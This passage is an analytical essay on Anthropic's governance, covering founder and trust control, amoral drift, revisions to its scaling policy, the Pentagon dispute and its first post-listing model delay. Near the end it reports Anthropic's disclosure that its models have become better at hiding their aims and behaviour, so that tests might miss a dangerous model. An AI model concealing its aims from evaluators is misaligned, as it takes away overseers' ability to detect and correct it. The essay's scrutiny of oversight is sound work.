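Fisch and Solomon argue that letting shareholders vote on an extension does not solve the problem. Shareholders gain control if the extension fails, so they have a reason to end even a useful arrangement. By the time of the vote, the founder's record should help them decide, but they may still be unable to judge plans for the next decade. Fisch and Solomon would rather companies experiment with clauses triggered by events, such as the founder's death or departure, a transfer of the shares, or a stake that has become too small. Those events are more closely related to the problem than a date is, though the Redstone lawsuits show that people may fight for years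 over whether a founder is still fit to control a company.

### When the vision is public safety

Goshen and Hamdani's defence only partly applies to a company with a safety mission. An AI company's founders may understand a danger that investors cannot verify, just as Ford understood something about cars that his investors did not. Secure control lets the founders delay a model without first persuading investors who see only the lost sales. If the delay prevents a disaster that would have ruined the company, investors benefit too.

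Goshen and Hamdani justify the founder's freedom by the extra profit that all shareholders will receive in proportion to their holdings. They explicitly distinguish this profit from non-monetary benefits that only the founder enjoys, such as pride or political power. Permanently withholding a profitable model may produce no such profit, because most of the benefit goes to the public. Defenders of that decision need a different argument, such as that investors knew about the mission when they bought their shares.

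A founder can easily abuse that argument by describing almost any personal cause as a public benefit. Shill (2023) warns that dual-class stock lets one or two people at the largest technology companies use vast corporate resources for personal as well as business ends. Anthropic's founders own about 10% of the company but have nearly 58% of the general vote, which fills only three of the seven board seats. That gap of about 48 points is more than twice the average gap that Cremers and colleagues found eight years after listing.

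The evidence on ageing is also less useful here, because it measures value to shareholders. A falling valuation could mean that a founder has become complacent or is giving up profit to protect people outside the company. A founder's technical knowledge may become outdated as AI changes, but the need for someone willing to refuse a profitable release may grow as models become more capable.

Fisch and Solomon's objections to fixed dates are stronger for a safety company. Shareholders who care mainly about returns would be most likely to vote against extending the founders' control when the founders were sacrificing the most profit. Founders who expected to lose control in a year might rush out a risky model while they could still supervise it. They might also use that year to sign safety commitments that later managers could not easily undo, which would help the mission even if investors objected.

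The proposed alternative of ending control when the founders' stake becomes too small would work badly for Anthropic, however. In Winden's sample, 54% of such clauses set the threshold at 10%, and Anthropic's founders would fall below that almost as soon as they began giving away the shares they have pledged. A clause that ends control when founders die or leave suits them better. The founder share already works roughly this way, since it ends when too few founders remain in the LLC.

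### What a trust or a company can prevent

Putting the votes in a trust or a company removes several of these causes. Neither dies, so no heirs inherit the votes or have to sell them to pay estate tax, and relatives cannot divide the votes and sell them separately, as the Bancrofts did. Danish foundations have in this way kept control of companies for more than a century. If the votes are also separate from the economic rights, as they are at Anthropic, people can sell or give away their ordinary shares without losing control.

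A high offer for the company tempts guardians to sell only if their trust or foundation would gain from the sale. Hershey's trust would have gained, but Anthropic's would not. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake, so a generous offer could tempt its directors with money for their charitable work.

A trust that controls a company's votes can refuse to sell the company, but it cannot make investors lend to it. If the company runs out of money, the trust may have to choose between accepting new terms and keeping control of a business too weak to have much influence. The Sulzbergers, who control The New York Times, could borrow at 14% because the sum was small. An AI company that needed hundreds of billions of dollars would have far fewer potential lenders, and they could demand changes to its charter.

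As the founder's abilities and beliefs fade, the mission comes to depend on who chooses the successors. A trust can select people for their judgement, while a family can only choose among its heirs. But every appointment can weaken the commitment to the mission. If each generation of trustees has a 90% chance of choosing successors as committed as itself, the commitment has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of surviving five handovers.

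Those handovers can happen quickly, as they did at Anthropic's trust. A trust's founders can write down what they want future trustees to know and believe, but later trustees will decide which candidates meet those criteria.

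## Checking whether control is used for the mission

Founders and trustees can keep all their votes and still give up the mission under pressure from outside the voting system or from their own reasoning.

### How a mission weakens without a change of control

When a safety decision lowers the share price, employees who own shares lose money and become easier to hire away. They usually earn their shares over several years, and if the price halves, so does the value of the shares they are still waiting for. A rival can then offer a new grant at full value. A lab that loses its best researchers can do less safety work, so even managers who care only about the mission have to watch the share price.

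Competition may lead a lab's guardians to approve a release they would have blocked if the lab had no rivals. If two labs have equally dangerous models and only one delays its release, the other's model still creates the danger and the lab that waits loses customers, so waiting can look pointless.

After a listing, shareholders can sue over what the company told them. People who buy shares in an American IPO can seek damages if the registration statement misstated or left out something important, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Later buyers generally have to prove intent or recklessness. Neither the founders' votes nor public benefit status is a defence. A company that promised to halt any model that failed a certain test, and then released one, could owe damages if its shares fell. Its lawyers therefore have reason to recommend vaguer promises, such as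 a promise only to weigh the risks, which would be harder to sue over. But the same rules also discourage a company from hiding a bad test result.

The people who control a company may also come to see commercial success as part of its mission. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a responsible company has more influence over its rivals when it leads them. If he is right, almost any sale that keeps Anthropic ahead also serves its mission. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the mission. But a leader who had lost interest in safety could also argue that staying ahead serves the mission, and outsiders would struggle to tell that leader from a sincere one.

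### The theory of amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to drop their social commitments over time. In their account, a buyer offers a premium for a "clean" company that it plans to make more profitable and "dirty". A shareholder with 100 shares worth $50 each might be offered $60 a share. Selling earns an extra $1,000, and refusing would not stop the takeover, so the shareholder feels little responsibility and sells. Managers who expect such an offer make the company dirty themselves to keep their jobs.

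Hart and Zingales suggested remedies that take power away from shareholders, such as unequal votes and boards like those of charitable foundations. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted such remedies, but that their missions are now vulnerable to "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers with a large claim on future profits. Engineers and cloud companies can withdraw something the lab cannot operate without, while an unhappy shareholder can only sell.

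Employees on ordinary salaries tend to prefer a stable employer to one that takes big risks. Shares weaken that preference because they pay off when a risk succeeds. Skilled AI developers also have little fear of unemployment if the risk fails. The chapter's main evidence is the 2023 revolt at OpenAI, when many employees were about to sell shares at a high price.

The chapter considers paying employees in shares, with more shares after three years if the company met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. However, somebody would have to measure safety, and a researcher's work might cause harm long after the three years had ended. The chapter suggests that an outside referee like Anthropic's trust do the measuring.

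A company could also raise money through debt whose terms penalize it for straying from its mission. One proposal is a bond that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals. Another is cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute the stakes of everyone who had pushed them to do so. The company could use the cash to pay staff and suppliers without giving them shares. But few investors would buy such debt on the scale AI requires. The chapter concludes that society should not leave serious AI risks to private arrangements.

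The argument explains the OpenAI revolt well but is weaker as a general prediction, because it relies heavily on that one case and the chapter acknowledges that its account of it is partly speculation. Employees can also push a company towards its mission. In the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic's refusal to loosen limits on military use. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and they might leave if the company dropped it. Fried and Reiter, the critics of irremovable guardians, worry about the opposite failure, in which guardians sacrifice too much for the mission.

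### The promise to pause

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy once included a promise to pause training if safety measures fell behind. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the framework's changes since 2023.

| Date | Change |
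|---|---|
| October 2024 | Keeps the promise to pause, replaces many detailed testing rules with general ones, and allows six months between full evaluations instead of three |
| March 2025 | Drops a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level in advance |
| May 2025 | No longer requires the current security standard to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Ends the unconditional promise to pause |
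| April 2026 | Lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| July 2026 | Guarantees fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with regular clearance |

Most of these changes are defensible individually. Anthropic has also admitted small breaches. In 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others (Anthropic, 2026).

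The February 2026 rewrite was far more important. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while careless rivals continued, those rivals would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It now publishes recommendations for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Semafor reported that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also cited the lack of effective regulation.

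Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If it has a significant lead, it will wait until it either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or loses its lead. If all its relevant rivals have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it makes no firm promise for a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to release would be greatest.

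A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better methods together normally make AI training nine times more effective in a year. Doubling that pace would mean two years' progress in one, making training 81 times (9 × 9) more effective. A model could be dangerous in other ways long before it reached this threshold.

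The timing somewhat supports the suspicion that Anthropic dropped the promise because keeping it was about to become expensive. On February 10, Anthropic said its newest model did not cross an important threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out confidently. It replaced the policy two weeks later. However, the new policy says that no developer had yet had to choose between pausing and letting careless rivals set the pace, and Anthropic may have preferred to decide before it faced that choice.

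In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will now rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He credits the company for saying so openly instead of quietly breaking its commitments later.

Anthropic lost no sales over the rewrite, but it lost credibility, because some employees had told outsiders to treat the policy as binding. The board can still approve changes that management proposes to the policy without the trust's consent. The trust could have appointed enough directors to reject the rewrite, but it had not yet done so. Outsiders don't know what the trustees advised, and nothing public shows that investors asked for the rewrite. The people with formal power gave up the promise themselves, and they say they did so because of rivals.

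The current policy gives the trust one significant power over risk decisions. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk report justifies going ahead, and they tell the board and the trust afterwards. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the report. But management has a lot of influence over whether a report counts as relying heavily on that argument.

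### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and organisations, so that they could repair flaws in widely used software before attackers found them, and offered up to $100 million in free usage.

Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, but nobody outside the company can reliably estimate how much they would have been worth. The loss may have been smaller than it looked, because computing capacity was scarce and Anthropic might have struggled to serve a large new model to all its customers. The announcement also advertised the model's abilities to the banks and technology companies most likely to pay for it.

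Management announced the restricted release about a week before the trust's appointees became a majority of the board, and the founders did not yet have their special share. So little of the credit belongs to Anthropic's two main safeguards. An ordinary company could also have justified the restriction as good business. The decision shows that Anthropic's leaders were willing to hold back a valuable product, but not that anyone could have forced them to.

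### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts.

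Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) draws on the court's opinion to recount what happened next. Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, the day Anthropic's new scaling policy took effect, and gave him until February 27 to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally found that using Claude in the department's systems created a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

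Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two separate legal powers. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful. Fortune (2026) reported that she found officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no real basis to believe Anthropic would sabotage its own model. She also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

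The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation in September. The majority said the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

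The direct cost looks small, since $200 million is slightly more than one day's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter pace. The designation also restricts defence contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work, and it may worry other customers. In April, the appeals court thought Anthropic would probably suffer "some irreparable harm" while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). But Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue growth at about 45%, so the company still grew fast despite the dispute. Anthropic could not have known in February that the damage would be so limited.

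Amodei and his colleagues decided to refuse before the trust had its board majority. The structure may still have helped, because outside investors elected only one director, and any who disliked the refusal could not easily replace the people responsible for it. But most of the credit belongs to the executives, since none of Anthropic's safeguards required them to refuse.

Within three days, Anthropic's leaders ended their promise to pause and kept another promise, at considerable risk, by refusing the Pentagon. Keeping the promise to pause could have made them fall behind rivals, while refusing the Pentagon risked one customer and some of their reputation. This suggests that competition is a stronger cause of Anthropic's drift from its mission than a demand from a powerful outsider.

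### The first delay after the listing

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next model. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei said the company would use the time to improve alignment and make the model harder to steal. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

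Reports disagree about what Anthropic delayed. Nolan writes that it pushed back the model's training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in general release. The difference matters because a company that delays only the release can still use the model internally, including to build the next one.

Anthropic's older models keep selling during the delay, so it loses only the extra sales the new model would have brought in. If the model had raised revenue by 10%, a six-week delay would cost about $0.8 billion at the third-quarter pace. Yet the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Investors may have been reassured about safety, or may have concluded that a model needing so much caution must be very powerful. At the offer price, a 7% rise adds about $1.4 billion to each founder's original stake, so this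 delay didn't test whether the founders would accept a loss.

Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had caused it. Nothing in the reports suggests that the trust or its directors demanded the delay. Still, the delay counts against the strongest version of the drift argument, since a newly listed company slowed down without waiting for its rivals. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down alone, and a six-week delay is only a small exception to that.

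The company's critics want much more. Shortly before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. The protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. Amodei has proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model for this purpose, but Anthropic will try only 14 days for now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

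### What the prospectus tells investors

Anthropic's prospectus states the directors' balancing duty on its cover, and the founders' letter calls the company "a deeply values-driven organization" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Investors therefore know that safety may cost them money, but they cannot work out how much.

The section on risks fills 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts it at 69,800 words, about four and a half times the length of Meta's. The section includes catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, and Nolan quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry may not be able to cover a catastrophic accident.

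Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading, it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary technical issues, because Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding like a normal company. He also thinks Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, which the company says it needs to keep up with its rivals. A month later, Amodei asked lawmakers to limit that practice.

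A long list of risks is compatible with Mowshowitz's reading. Companies list every danger they can think of because warnings help them defend themselves if investors sue, so a warning that AI might cause a disaster does not show which profits Anthropic would give up to prevent one. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors. This is largely because securities law requires companies to inform investors. The public has to rely on the documents Anthropic publishes under its own safety policy.

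### How an outsider can check

An outsider can start with the scaling policy, because Anthropic publishes each version, usually with a marked-up comparison to the one before. The outsider can check whether any requirements have become goals, and whether a change came shortly before a model that would have broken the old rule. On December 2, two days after the company announced the delay, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current. The delay and the 14-day wait were therefore voluntary steps that management could reverse.

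Anthropic's safety roadmap sets public goals with dates, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives the goals it has completed or significantly changed. In October, for example, Anthropic completed a goal almost three months early by building an internal system that is at least as good at finding ways around its safeguards as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Making a goal easier as its deadline approaches would be a worse sign than missing the goal and reporting it. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

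Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months. The most revealing part is the argument that the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic argues that a model is acceptable mainly because rivals' models are just as dangerous, readers should check whether the board and the trust approved the report.

As a listed company, Anthropic must report within four business days when a director leaves or it amends its charter. No such rule clearly covers trustees, so outsiders should also compare the trust's published membership over time.

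| Event | More worrying if | Less worrying if |
|---|---|---|
| A trustee leaves | The seat stays empty, or the trustee takes a job at Anthropic | The trust soon appoints someone who understands the technology |
| Anthropic amends its policy | The change removes a limit that the next model would exceed | The change corrects a mistake Anthropic has disclosed or adds an outside check |
| Anthropic delays a model | The delay ends on schedule without an account of what improved | Anthropic extends the delay after a rival releases a similar model |
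| Safety researchers resign | Several object to the same decision | They give unrelated reasons and remain free to criticise the company |

Outside evaluators can examine evidence that the public cannot see. Under Anthropic's scaling policy, reviewers receive a nearly complete risk report and have 30 days to comment publicly on its reasoning, its conclusions and whether Anthropic was right to leave material out of the public version. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Amodei says the company has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's.

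Anthropic has to commission these reviews only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk, though the trust can request one at any time. The reviewers may finish after the board and the trust have considered the report, and they cannot publish confidential details such as a model's design, cost or size. A separate, roughly annual review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were sensible.

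Even evaluators with full access may not learn why managers made a decision or what the trustees told the managers in private. Nolan also reports that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at hiding their aims and behaviour, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline". An evaluator could then honestly report that the tests found nothing wrong with a dangerous model.

Evaluators cannot stop a release either. But if they reported that Anthropic had released a model despite bad results in the company's own tests, the trustees would have grounds to replace directors, and shareholders with $2 million of stock could ask a court whether the board had balanced its duties at all.
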